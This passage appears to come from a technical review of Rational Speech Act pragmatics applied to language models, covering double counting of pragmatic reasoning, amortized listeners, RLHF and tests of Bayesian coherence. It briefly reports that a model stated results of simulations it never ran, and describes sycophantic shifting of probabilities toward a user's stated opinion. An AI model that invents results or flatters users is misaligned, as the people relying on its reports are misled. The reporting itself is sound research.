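| RSA with the model's priors and speaker probabilities | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
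| RSA with the model's priors only | above 0.9 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |

RSA worked best when the language model supplied only the priors. The researchers set the literal meaning of each number by hand, so "$10,000" meant exactly $10,000 and the calculation contained only one round of pragmatic reasoning. The comparison favors RSA somewhat, because the researchers fitted two of its parameters to the human data.

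These results show that language models don't automatically learn every kind of pragmatic inference from text, but they may still have learned the one in the red key example, which involves comparing words that are all literally true. The irony study used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all the models in both studies are now old. Newer ones may need less help with irony and exaggeration, which would make double counting more of a concern.

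Evidence from smaller learned models is also mixed. In *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (2018), people played a word-association game, and a literal model based on how often words occur together in text predicted their answers best. Adding pragmatic layers exaggerated small differences between words. This fits the double-counting argument, but the same thing happened with ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations, so the pragmatics in ordinary text may not be the cause. In the color game, by contrast, the best blend of listeners went slightly further than one round of RSA, although people had written the training descriptions for a listener who could see all three colors.

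### Alternatives written by the language model

Language models can write alternative utterances for situations where nobody could list them by hand, but the choice of alternatives can distort the result. In the irony study, Llama 3.1 8B read each scenario and wrote 50 things the speaker might have said. Many stated the intended meaning plainly, such as "Her scores were well below average" for the teacher's comment.

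In this invented example, the language model already leans towards irony and gives "not clever" 0.70 and "clever" 0.30. It has written four alternatives, all saying that the student did badly, and it gives "not clever" 0.95 for each. The denominator of the RSA formula is then 0.70 + 4 × 0.95 = 4.5 for "not clever" and 0.30 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.5 for "clever". Dividing 0.70 by 4.5 and 0.30 by 0.5 and normalizing gives "not clever" only 0.21, because RSA treats the four paraphrases as evidence that the teacher would have said something else to mean "not clever". With one alternative for each meaning, "not clever" would have received 0.64.

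The same problem appears in the study's results. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues made the prior over meanings uniform, the version without strategies fell from 0.76 to 0.44, well below the language model's 0.73 before the RSA round. The pragmatic step therefore made the interpretation worse, and the prior compensated for it. The language model's interpretation already took the context into account, so the prior counted the context a second time. This probably helped because the context in these scenarios usually supports the intended meaning.

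The researchers suggest generating alternatives for each meaning separately. The Wavelength study did this by asking for one clue per target, which prevents a single meaning from getting most of the alternatives. This doesn't solve the problem completely, because at the ends of the scale, clues for neighboring targets can also suggest an extreme value. In one example, this made the listener less confident in a correct guess.

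The Wavelength speakers did better with 32 alternatives than with 10 because a speaker can use the best one. For a listener, alternatives only affect the denominator, and the researchers saw no significant benefit from adding more.

### Ways to avoid the second round

One solution is to prompt the language model to judge whether "red" is true of each object, rather than to infer what a person means by "red". The answer is yes for both the key and the cup, so the listener's probability returns to 0.50, and one round of RSA can then be applied without counting pragmatic reasoning twice. The hand-written meanings in the number study served the same purpose.

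This approach needs an answer for every pair of utterance and goal, so 50 utterances and 20 goals would require 1,000 answers. Yes-or-no answers also fit some sentences poorly. For example, "early winter" isn't simply true or false of the number 70. The model's judgments may not be entirely literal, since people sometimes call a true statement false when it is misleading, and a model can learn this from them.

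Another solution is to start with a speaker that is not given the other objects as input, like Andreas and Klein's captioning network, so that any preference for words that distinguish the target must come from the RSA calculation. With a general-purpose language model, a researcher could describe only the red cup in the prompt and score "red" and "cup" as ways of asking for it.

A more thorough method is to learn the literal meanings through the pragmatic layers. Monroe and Potts gave their literal speaker a set of adjustable weights θ, built a listener on that speaker and a pragmatic speaker on that listener, and chose the weights that made the *pragmatic* speaker most likely to produce people's descriptions:

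$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log S_1(u_i \mid g_i; \theta)$$

They also added a penalty for large weights. If people say "cup" because it is clearer than "red", the layers can account for that choice, so the weights don't have to make "red" a bad description of cups. The weights can still capture habits that RSA doesn't predict, such as mentioning that someone is a person.

In 22.5% of descriptions of people, this model produced exactly the set of attributes that the human speaker had mentioned. A literal speaker with the same features did so in 17.8% of cases, and a standard RSA speaker without learned meanings did so in 2.5%. On descriptions of furniture, the learned literal and pragmatic speakers performed about equally well, at 28.1% and 27.6%. McDowell and Goodman (2019), in *Learning from Omission*, applied this kind of training to listeners and found that it made their interpretations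 more accurate, especially when data was scarce and the language was complex.

Naszádi and colleagues compared reasoning during training with reasoning added afterwards. Their artificial speakers described colored shapes and followed the RSA rule exactly, so the researchers knew how much each speaker reasoned. A network trained as a literal listener on ordinary pragmatic speakers scored 85.5% with such speakers, and adding RSA after training raised the score only to 85.6%. With speakers who expected a pragmatic listener, the gain was larger but still small, from 80.5% to 81.2%.

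In a separate and harder training setup, networks that reasoned while learning did about four points better than literal learners.

| Speaker during training | Literal learner (%) | Pragmatic learner (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a literal listener | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| Expects a pragmatic listener | 79.1 | 83.2 |

Both kinds of learner did better with a speaker who expected a literal listener, because that speaker gave longer descriptions. These experiments used only one- or two-word messages. The method is hard to extend to ordinary language because the pragmatic speaker has to consider every possible message.

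Fitting α to human data is much easier but less reliable. In the red key example, α = 1.23 would leave the language model's correct answer of 0.89 unchanged. But if the same model interprets another word literally and starts at 0.50, α = 1.23 raises the probability only to 0.63 when the right answer is 0.89, so no single value suits both words. Setting α to zero doesn't turn RSA off, because the speaker then chooses at random among all the words the model allows, and the listener ignores what it heard and returns to the prior. A blend of the two listeners is safer in this respect because it can return the language model's answer unchanged.

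The last option is to start from the speaker. *Neural pragmatic Natural Language Generation*, a page from the linguist Michael Franke's course, contrasts "classic" RSA, which begins with a literal listener, with "inverse" RSA, which begins with a literal speaker. A literal speaker is often easier to build, because an ordinary image captioner can approximate it.

For goal inference, a language model that has learned from pragmatic speakers can supply the speaker's probabilities directly. If it correctly estimates how often people say "red" for each object, Bayes' rule gives the key a probability of 0.89 without another round of RSA. This calculation counts the speakers' pragmatic choices and the prior once each. Its accuracy depends on how well the model imitates speakers. In the number study, replacing the RSA speaker's probabilities with the language model's lowered the correlation with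 people from above 0.9 to about 0.8.

Multiplying these speaker probabilities by the language model's own interpretation would wrongly count the evidence from the word twice, because both already reflect it. In the example, the odds for the key would rise from 8.5:1 to 72:1. The Wavelength researchers tried such a listener, and it did about as well as their main RSA listener. They had divided each clue's log probability by the clue's length, which weakened the second count.

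Whether to add a round of RSA to a speaker model depends on what the prompt contains. If the prompt describes the whole room, the model's probabilities can already reflect the contrast between the key and the cup, in which case Bayes' rule is enough. If the prompt describes only the object the person wants, one round of RSA can supply the contrast. The CLIPS speaker doesn't take the listener into account, so adding a round of RSA to it wouldn't count pragmatic reasoning twice.

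## Listeners trained to give the answer in one step

An explicit listener has to repeat its calculation for every sentence. In Lin and colleagues' flight game, the program draws new samples from the posterior over preferences each time the customer speaks. Developers can do most of this work in advance by training a network on many simulated requests. The trained network, called an amortized listener, goes straight from a sentence and a situation to a probability for each goal.

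### Training on simulated requests

Each training example takes three steps:

1. Draw a situation c and a goal g from the prior.
2. Draw an utterance u from the speaker model, given that goal and situation.
3. Show the network u and c, and adjust it to give the true goal a higher probability.

If q(g | u, c) is the probability that the network gives to goal g, training maximizes the average

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{g \sim P(g)}\;\mathbb{E}_{u \sim S_1(u \mid g,c)}\big[\log q(g \mid u,c)\big]$$

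The network never sees a posterior, only single goals, yet the best possible network outputs the exact posterior. To see why, take all the simulated cases with the same utterance and situation. Among them, each goal occurs with frequency P(g | u, c), so the average score is

$$\sum_g P(g \mid u,c)\log q(g \mid u,c) = \sum_g P(g \mid u,c)\log P(g \mid u,c) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from P. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same.

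In the red key example with α = 1, suppose we simulate 300 rounds, 100 for each object. The speaker says "red" about 83 times, 50 times for the red key and 33 times for the red cup. On those rounds, a network that gives the key a probability of 0.60 gets an average score of −0.67, compared with −0.69 for a probability of 0.50 and −0.98 for 0.90. The network therefore scores highest when it outputs the pragmatic listener's answer, and it does this without computing what else the speaker could have said.

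Ordinary language-model training uses the same kind of score, with the next token in place of the goal. *Everything Is Prediction* therefore describes this training as a learned, amortized form of Bayesian prediction, but adds that real language models pass only some of the tests a Bayesian predictor should pass.

### Where the network departs from the posterior

A real network has limited capacity, so it can't match the posterior everywhere. The objective averages over simulated utterances, so errors on common requests count more than errors on rare ones. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* similarly describes Bayes-optimal performance as an average over the training tasks. It also cites evidence that transformers, the networks behind most language models, come closer to Bayesian estimators as their capacity grows.

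Limited data causes a second kind of error. With α = 4, a person who wants the red cup says "red" only 6% of the time. A training set with 50 rounds per object has about a one in 20 chance of containing no such case, and the network may then learn that "red" rules out the cup. Simulated data is easy to generate, so developers can usually fix this by adding more.

Utterances outside the simulated distribution are a harder problem. If the simulated speaker never says "the crimson thing", the training objective does not determine how the network should interpret it. With an explicit listener, a low total likelihood at least signals the problem. The network gives no such signal, because it provides no total likelihood and its probabilities sum to one for any input.

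Even a perfect network inherits the speaker model's mistakes. In the colored-shape game that Naszádi and colleagues used, the literal listener scored five percentage points lower with speakers that expected a pragmatic listener. Those speakers also used fewer words per message (1.09 against 1.24), so part of the drop comes from having less information.

A pragmatic learner taught by the terser speakers performed as well as a literal learner taught by the more explicit ones, so modeling how the speaker reasons made up for the shorter messages.

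### A speaker trained against a listener

White, Mu and Goodman applied amortization to the speaker in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*. Their speaker network receives three images, one of them the target, and writes a description. A listener network, already trained on descriptions and then frozen, reads it. The speaker's loss for a description u of target t is

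$$\mathcal{L}(u) = -\log L_0(t \mid u) + C(u)$$

This is the RSA speaker's utility with the sign reversed. It leaves out the sum over alternative utterances, so the speaker doesn't need to evaluate them even during training. Training makes descriptions more likely if they are short and lead the listener to the target. An approximation for discrete choices lets the training signal pass back from the listener to each word.

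The researchers used two datasets. ShapeWorld has 76,000 games with artificial descriptions of colored shapes and a 15-word vocabulary. The other has about 46,000 rounds of the color game and roughly 1,400 different words. They compared the amortized speaker with several others, including a captioner that was given only the target, a contextual captioner that was given all three images, and a re-scoring speaker that chose among five sampled captions. They evaluated the results using separately trained listener networks.

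In the color game, the amortized speaker led these listeners to the target 94% of the time, more often than any other speaker. The simple captioner did so 67% of the time. Both the amortized and re-scoring speakers did better than the human descriptions. In ShapeWorld, the simple captioner scored 73%, while the amortized and re-scoring speakers came close to the full RSA calculation. The amortized speaker was about as fast as the captioner because it wrote only one description. When the test games had colors or shapes missing from training, the amortized speaker came closest to full RSA, while the contextual captioner did poorly.

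An internal model of the listener seems to have been important. A speaker with the same architecture, trained only on whether the listener picked the right image, did no better than the simple captioner in ShapeWorld and failed to learn the color game.

The amortized speaker's wording also drifted away from ordinary English. New listener networks still understood it, but the researchers didn't test it on people, so we can't conclude from the 94% that the speaker communicates better than people do.

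A listener needs a different objective from a speaker because it has to output a probability for every goal, while a speaker needs only one good sentence. The speaker's loss rewards utility but not variety. Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that RSA balances the two, so without a reward for variety, the ideal speaker always chooses a best utterance, as if α were infinite. In the room with the red key, such a speaker might always say "key" for the red key and "cup" for the cup. A listener trained on these utterances would never encounter the word "red".

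Developers need training data in which requests appear at realistic frequencies to train an amortized listener properly. If an RSA speaker generates those requests, it still has to compare alternative requests to do so, so amortization avoids that calculation only once the listener is in use.

### Replacing the calculation with a ranking

In program synthesis, the goals are computer programs and the utterances are examples of what the program should do. A user who gives the string "123-7890" probably wants a pattern for three digits, a hyphen and four digits. A pattern that matches every string also fits, but someone who wanted it would probably have chosen a different example. RSA models this inference, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of programs.

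Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, replaced the slow RSA listener with a single ranking of all the programs. They first ran the RSA speaker and listener with each other and recorded how the listener ranked the programs that fitted each set of examples. They then combined these rankings into one, either by repeatedly swapping pairs of programs in a list or by training a small network to score each program. When a user gives examples, a fast search finds every program that fits them, and the system returns the highest-ranked one.

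Eight people tried this on a set of 3,500 regular expressions (patterns for matching text), where the exact calculation would have been too slow for live use. They communicated the right pattern 93.75% of the time with the ranking and 65.63% of the time with a literal system that treated all fitting patterns as equally likely.

The researchers also replayed examples from two earlier studies where the exact calculation was feasible. One study used 17,976 programs that draw patterns on a grid, and the other used 350 regular expressions. The table shows how often each method found the right program.

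| Programs and system the people had used | Literal (%) | Ranking by swaps (%) | Ranking by network (%) | Exact RSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, literal system | 63.8 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Grid patterns, pragmatic system | 15.5 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 91.8 |
| Regular expressions, literal system | 28.3 | 81.7 | 35.0 | 88.3 |
| Regular expressions, pragmatic system | 13.3 | 68.3 | 28.3 | 81.7 |

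Both rankings ran more than 100 times faster than exact RSA. In each domain, one ranking came fairly close to exact RSA and the other fell well short in at least one test. The network probably needed the larger set of programs to learn a useful score. A developer would therefore have to test both rankings before choosing one.

Pu and colleagues proved that a ranking can reproduce the listener's order exactly if the user gives a single example and each example either fits a program or doesn't. Every step of RSA then multiplies a row or a column of the table of meanings by a constant. The pragmatic listener's probabilities therefore have the form

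$$L_1(g \mid u) = M(u,g)\,r(u)\,k(g)$$

where r depends only on the utterance and k only on the goal. If an utterance fits two goals, their relative probability is k(g)/k(g′), whatever the utterance was.

In the red key example with α = 1, k is 1 for the red key and 0.67 for both the red cup and the blue key, so "red" favors the red key over the cup by 0.60 to 0.40, and "key" favors it over the blue key by the same amount. In this room, all of the pragmatic reasoning is equivalent to a fixed preference for the red key.

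However, the preference applies only to this room. If someone takes the blue key away, "key" identifies the red key uniquely, and "red" becomes equally likely to mean the red key or the cup. An assistant would need either a new ranking whenever the available objects changed or a network that takes the situation as input.

With several examples, even a fixed set of programs can produce cycles, in which one sequence of examples favors program A over B and another favors B over A. No single ranking can reproduce both preferences. The same problem arises with a person's movements. In the room, the word "red" favors the key, but a step to the left should favor the cup. A ranking that uses evidence only to rule goals out can't switch from the key to the cup, because the step is possible under either goal. It also can't distinguish a probability of 0.60 from one of 0.89, which an assistant needs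 to do when deciding whether to ask a question.

The PRAX method in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) is closer to the definition of an amortized listener. Self-play between speaker and listener models produces pairs of programs and examples. Pragmatic inference selects informative examples from these pairs, and a neural synthesizer is trained on them without any human data. The synthesizer can rank programs differently for different examples, so cycles don't limit it in the same way. Pu and colleagues suggest using this kind of sampling to generate data for their rankings too, since running exact RSA in advance is probably the main bottleneck.

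### Teaching a language model with a Bayesian assistant

Qiu and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They used two methods to further train the three small models that had barely improved in their flight task, both with simulated conversations with 624 types of user. Oracle teaching trained the models to give the flight the user chose, while Bayesian teaching trained them to give the exact Bayesian assistant's recommendation, which was often wrong in the early rounds.

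They tested the models on flights and then, without more training, on hotels and on real products from a simulated shopping site. The table shows accuracy after the last round.

| Model | Extra training | Flights (%) | Hotels (%) | Shopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Oracle | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
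| | Oracle | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Oracle | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The exact calculation reaches 81% on flights. It is hard to run for the shopping task because the possible preferences are too varied to list, so transfer from flights is most useful there. Models trained directly on shopping data still did better than models trained on flights. The advantage of Bayesian over oracle teaching was smaller in shopping, at only 3 points for Qwen.

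The models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, than from the user's true choices, even though the objective above uses the true goal. With unlimited data and capacity, both methods should lead to the same recommendations. With limited data, the guesses probably work better because the user's true choice is a noisy signal. After one round, the evidence may slightly favor one flight while the user wants another. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on the evidence, so the model can learn the rule from fewer examples.

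The researchers also tested the models on choices by 500 people. The Bayesian-taught models again improved over the rounds and beat the oracle-taught ones. They also beat the exact Bayesian assistant, which handled people's inconsistent choices less well. The original models did well at first without learning anything about the individual, probably because most people prefer cheap flights. Bayesian teaching used a prior in which all preferences were equally likely, which matched real customers poorly.

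All three tasks involve inferring preferences from choices among listed options, so they provide no direct evidence that a model taught this way would learn more from how someone phrases a request.

### Human feedback as a kind of pragmatic training

Many assistants go through another kind of training that may include pragmatic reasoning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's responses, developers fit a reward model to those judgments, and further training makes high-reward responses more likely. Nguyen has argued that this approximates inference in a *bounded pragmatic speaker*. Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *CRAFT*, give its form as

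$$S(u \mid z,c) \propto S_{\text{base}}(u \mid z,c)\;L(z \mid u,c)$$

Here z is what the speaker intends to convey, the base speaker proposes utterances, and L is an internal model of how well a listener would recover z from each one. This closely resembles the score that Andreas and Klein used to choose captions.

The link to RLHF comes from its usual objective, which rewards good responses and penalizes moving too far from the base speaker:

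$$J(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim S}[R(u)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,S_{\text{base}})$$

The distribution that maximizes it is

$$S^*(u) \propto S_{\text{base}}(u)\,\exp(R(u)/\tau)$$

This has the same form as the bounded pragmatic speaker, with exp(R/τ) in place of the listener. Since J(S) equals a constant minus τ times KL(S ‖ S*), training moves the network toward S*. Fitting a tractable distribution to a target this way is called variational inference.

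Suppose a base speaker who wants the red cup says "red" with probability 0.60 and "cup" with probability 0.40, and the reward is the logarithm of the literal listener's probability for the cup. The probability of "cup" rises to 0.57 with τ = 1 and to 0.91 with τ = 0.25. Therefore, 1/τ corresponds to α.

The argument assumes that the reward measures whether a listener would understand the intended meaning, but raters may also reward politeness or an answer they already agree with. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out a further assumption, that a single reward function underlies people's feedback. The standard method also keeps only the most probable estimate of that function, discarding uncertainty about what the raters wanted.

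*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes Nguyen's proposal as a claim that RLHF enables models to anticipate a listener's interpretation. The mathematics alone doesn't establish how well they do this. According to Nath and colleagues, any language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker if it fills both the speaker and listener roles itself, so the description covers poor communicators as well as good ones. They list three ways such a speaker can fail: limited search, flawed pragmatics and inefficient inference. In their building game, several models with partial views had to instruct another model, and stronger reasoning did not reliably improve coordination.

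The main limitation for goal inference is that z represents what the model intends to say rather than the person's goal. RLHF can teach an assistant which reply people tend to prefer to a given request, but it doesn't produce a probability for each goal the person might have had. Any inference about goals happens within the step from request to reply.

### What can still change after training

An amortized listener that outputs probabilities can adapt to a new prior without retraining. We divide out the prior used in training and multiply by the new one:

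$$q_{\text{new}}(g \mid u,c) \propto q(g \mid u,c)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(g)}{P_{\text{train}}(g)}$$

In the red key example, a listener trained with equal priors and α = 1 assigns probability 0.60 to the red key and 0.40 to the red cup after "red". If the prior should instead be 0.1 for the red key, 0.4 for the red cup and 0.5 for the blue key, we can multiply the listener's probabilities by the new priors, because the equal training priors cancel. The weights are then 0.60 × 0.1 for the red key and 0.40 × 0.4 for the red cup, which normalize to 0.27 and 0.73.

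This reweighting is exact if the network is exact and the speaker stays the same. A speaker who knew the new prior, and expected the literal listener to use it, would choose words slightly differently, and the full calculation would then give 0.23 and 0.77. Reweighting also can't recover a goal to which the network gives zero probability, and it magnifies errors about goals that were rare in training.

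We can add new evidence from actions just as easily. If the network learned only from words, we can multiply its output for each goal by the probability of each step under that goal, as in the original model. We can't do this with a network that returns only a recommendation or a ranking.

The network's output can't be corrected in this way for a change of α, because it doesn't contain enough information. In the original room, raising α from 1 to 4 changes the key's probability from 0.60 to 0.89. Suppose another room has a red key, a blue key, a red cup and a blue cup, and only the cups are small. The speaker can say "red", "key", "cup" or "small". Each word fits two objects, so a person who wants the red key has two equally good words and a person who wants the red cup has three. "Red" again gives the key a probability of 0.60 when α = 1, but this probability stays the same for any higher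 α, because no word is better than another.

The listener gives the same output for both rooms at α = 1 but different outputs at α = 4, so no formula applied to the output alone can be right for both. The developer has to retrain the network, or train it from the start on many values of α and supply the value as an input. New words, costs or goals also usually require more training.

Changing the prior is less direct in a language model that has learned to imitate a Bayesian assistant, because nobody can simply read the model's prior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tried to change the priors of Qiu and colleagues' models. They averaged a model's internal activity over 500 cases in which the Bayesian assistant was most confident of a certain preference, such as one for low prices. They then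 blended this average into the model's activity during new conversations.

If the model used the inserted belief correctly, its recommendation would change exactly when the explicit assistant's did. The researchers averaged accuracy over cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't, so chance was about 0.5. The Bayesian-taught Gemma model scored 0.77 and the oracle-taught one 0.52. Inserting the belief worked only across eight layers of the network and more than 30 tokens. Inserting it at a single layer and token had no effect.

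The researchers also estimated the models' beliefs from their internal activity and used code to calculate recommendations from those estimates. For the Bayesian-taught model, these recommendations matched the exact assistant's 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own answers. For the oracle-taught model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had encoded useful information about the user that it didn't fully use. A developer could change the prior by reweighting the extracted beliefs, but any errors in extracting them would remain.

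## Testing whether a model's speaker and listener agree

Researchers can check whether a language model's speaker and listener agree using only the model's outputs, which is simpler than extracting beliefs from its internal activity. Under Bayes' rule, the model's prior and its estimates as a speaker determine what it should conclude as a listener. A researcher can ask the model for all three and compare its conclusions as a listener with those calculated from the other two.

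### The basic test

The researcher describes one situation and gets three things from the model: the prior P(g), the utterance likelihood P(u | g) for each goal, and the posterior P(g | u). Ordinary code then combines the prior and the likelihoods, and the researcher compares the result with the posterior that the model gave. For two goals, the comparison is easiest in log odds:

$$\log\frac{P(g_1 \mid u)}{P(g_2 \mid u)} - \log\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} = \log\frac{P(u \mid g_1)}{P(u \mid g_2)}$$

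The left side is how far the model's belief moved, and the right side is how far it should have moved given the model's own likelihoods.

In this invented example, a model's speaker and listener disagree. Before anyone speaks, the model gives the red key and the red cup a probability of 0.50 each. It estimates that a person who wants the key would say "red" with probability 0.50, and a person who wants the cup would say it with probability 0.10. These numbers imply a posterior of 0.83 for the key. But when asked directly what a person who says "red" wants, the model gives the key only 0.60. Its log-odds for the key rose by 0.41 nats, about a quarter of the 1.61 nats implied by its likelihoods.

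The test doesn't show which number is wrong. If people who want the cup really say "red" a third of the time, 0.60 is the right posterior and the mistake is in the speaker's estimate. A model can also pass the test when its speaker and listener are both wrong but agree with each other.

### Comparisons with the RSA model

Some earlier studies compared a language model with an RSA model instead of with itself. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* compared a Llama model with an RSA speaker on 2,940 games, each with seven pieces of furniture that differed in size, color, type and orientation. The researchers prompted the model to identify one piece in as few words as possible.

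Some of the alternative descriptions were the model's own most probable phrasings, and others came from a program that combined the objects' features by rule. There were also two definitions of literal meaning. Under one, a description is false if it mentions a feature that contradicts the object. The other uses the language model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the description fits.

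| Source of literal meaning | Correlation of scores | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.303 | 0.736 |
| Language model's own answers | 0.291 | 0.606 |

The second row is close to a self-consistency test, because the same model supplied the meanings and the speaker's scores. The ranking correlations are fairly high, partly because the model's own phrasings are easy to separate from the rule-built ones. Among the model's own phrasings alone, the correlations ranged from about −0.25 to 0.50. The model tended to favor full literal descriptions over the shorter ones the RSA speaker preferred. The researchers found no clear alignment with RSA, but people also mention more than they need to, so a departure from RSA isn't necessarily a departure from human speech.

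A year earlier, *Large Language Models Behave (Almost) As Rational Speech Actors* (Carenini, Bodot and colleagues, 2023) had reported that an RSA model predicted GPT-2 XL's interpretations of metaphors well. The study tested GPT-2 XL as a listener, on sentences of the form "X is Y" with a restricted set of meanings. Both studies are now dated, since each used one small model.

Later work gives reasons to be cautious about a good fit. *Metaphor and Large Language Models (2025)* tested whether models could draw the right inferences from sentences containing metaphors, and found that word overlap and sentence length affected the results more than the metaphors did. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* fitted an RSA model of polite speech to newer closed models, which had to choose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The fitted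 weights on honesty and kindness shifted in the expected direction when the prompt asked for one or the other, and they shifted more than people's did. RSA can therefore summarize how these models choose words. But the study fitted only the speaker, so it did not test whether the same models would interpret such remarks in a way that matches how they choose them.

### Moore's paradox

Zheng and colleagues compared each model's listener directly with its own speaker. They used sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that these sentences can be true even though nobody can sensibly assert them. The example no longer sounds odd if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

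Eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly made the right judgments. Like people, they generally accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions. With reasoning switched on, changing the context from asserting a sentence to reading it aloud raised acceptance of Moore's sentences by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence.

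To find out where these judgments came from, the researchers described 12 situations that differed in the facts, the speaker's evidence, her belief and what she was doing. As a speaker, each model rated how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each situation. As a listener, it rated how likely each situation was, given that she had said one of the sentences. If the speaker would never say a sentence in some situation, Bayes' rule gives that situation a posterior of zero whatever the prior, so the researchers could look for contradictions between the two sets of ratings without knowing the prior. Ratings rarely fall to exactly zero, so the researchers set a cut-off for each model using two situations with obvious answers.

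In one situation, a woman has checked that a glass skywalk is safe, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. As speakers, most of the models had her say it was unsafe and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that." As listeners, the same models took that sentence as a sign that she might be in this situation.

Without reasoning, the listeners accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that their own speakers had ruled out, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range was 27% to 58%. Three models matched their own speakers in every situation without reasoning, but only one did with reasoning.

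The written reasoning suggests a different source for the correct answers. When the sentence came without context, the model named the paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence, in 70% of the traces. No trace contained reasoning from the woman's evidence and beliefs to what she could say. The traces may not reflect how the model reached its answers, and the cut-off makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the mismatch between the ratings doesn't depend on the traces. A developer who checks that a model interprets requests correctly still has to check its speaker scores.

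### Updating on new evidence

Several recent studies apply the basic test to belief updates in general. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) uses evidence much like a user's remark. In one example, a person says "I prefer reading social observers", and the model estimates whether their favorite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The study takes all the probabilities from the tokens of base models with up to 14 billion parameters and makes 6,460 comparisons per model.

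They measured the correlation between the two sides of the log-odds equation above. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5. But a model whose beliefs always moved half as far as they should would still have a perfect correlation, so the slope matters too. Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1, but the measured slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, meaning that beliefs moved by less than half a nat for each nat of evidence in the likelihoods.

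The researchers call this under-updating and suspect it is linked to how improbable the evidence sentences were. Accumulated token errors may instead have made the likelihoods too extreme, in which case the direct answers may have been more sensible.

A model can also pass the test by accident. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for priors, likelihoods and posteriors as percentages, then repeated the posterior question with an opinion from the user or a third party. As an invented example, suppose a model's prior and likelihoods imply a posterior of 0.80, but it answers 0.70. If the user adds "I think she wants the key" and the model raises its answer to 0.80 to please the user, its error disappears for the wrong reason. *BASIL* found that such sycophancy usually increased the error in models that already over-updated, but could hide under-updating.

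Newer models follow Bayes' rule much more closely when they can reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models play 20 Questions about animals and compared their beliefs with those obtained by applying Bayes' rule to the models' own likelihoods for single answers. Without reasoning, all five models drifted far from Bayes' rule after a few questions, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it could reason. In an invented protein-classification task whose rules were in the prompt, reasoning models calculated the posterior almost exactly. When the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run, but it matched the Bayesian answer once it could run code.

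Reasoning therefore improved coherence in 20 Questions but reduced it in the study of Moore's paradox, perhaps because the two tasks involve different kinds of evidence. Answers in 20 Questions depend on facts about the object, such as whether a dolphin swims, while the meaning of an odd sentence depends on why someone would choose to say it. An assistant that interprets requests also has to infer why people say what they do, so success at 20 Questions is only partly reassuring.

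Consistency also depends on whether researchers ask for related probabilities in one conversation or several. Filbry and colleagues looked for sets of probabilities that would let a bettor profit whatever happened, such as 0.6 and 0.5 for two outcomes that can't both occur. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, they found such sets in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Hybrids often score each goal in a separate call. Code can make the resulting posteriors sum to one, but it can't remove other inconsistencies between the calls.

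Another test, which doesn't need a likelihood for each goal, uses the principle that a listener's expected belief after a request should equal its belief before it. In the room with the red key, the red cup and the blue key, with α = 1, the listener first gives the red key a probability of 0.33. The speaker says "red" or "key" 56% of the time, and either word raises that probability to 0.60. Any other word lowers it to zero, so the average is 0.56 × 0.60, which is still 0.33. If the listener jumped to 0.89 after either word, the average would be 0.49, so it would expect to become more confident in the red key before hearing anything. *From Drift to Coherence (2026)* applied this principle by having models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while reading their own earlier answers. The models' beliefs drifted in the early rounds, although those answers gave them no new information.

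All of these tests examine stated probabilities, which may not guide a model's actions. A model could give the key a probability of 0.83 and still hand over the cup. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another (2026)* therefore tests whether a model's elicited beliefs explain its actions. It separately tests whether those beliefs obey the rules of probability, because a model could act on its stated beliefs even when they are inconsistent with each other.

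### Human agreement, calibration and coherence

Researchers use the word "accurate" for three different standards. A listener can agree with human judgments, assigning the probabilities people would assign. It can be calibrated, so that goals it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. It can also be coherent, so that its posteriors follow from its own priors and likelihoods.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that people say "red" in 100 rounds and want the key in 80 of them. Human judges who hear the word give the key a probability of 0.60 on average. Three language models have priors and speaker scores that imply a probability of 0.89, but they give different answers when asked directly.

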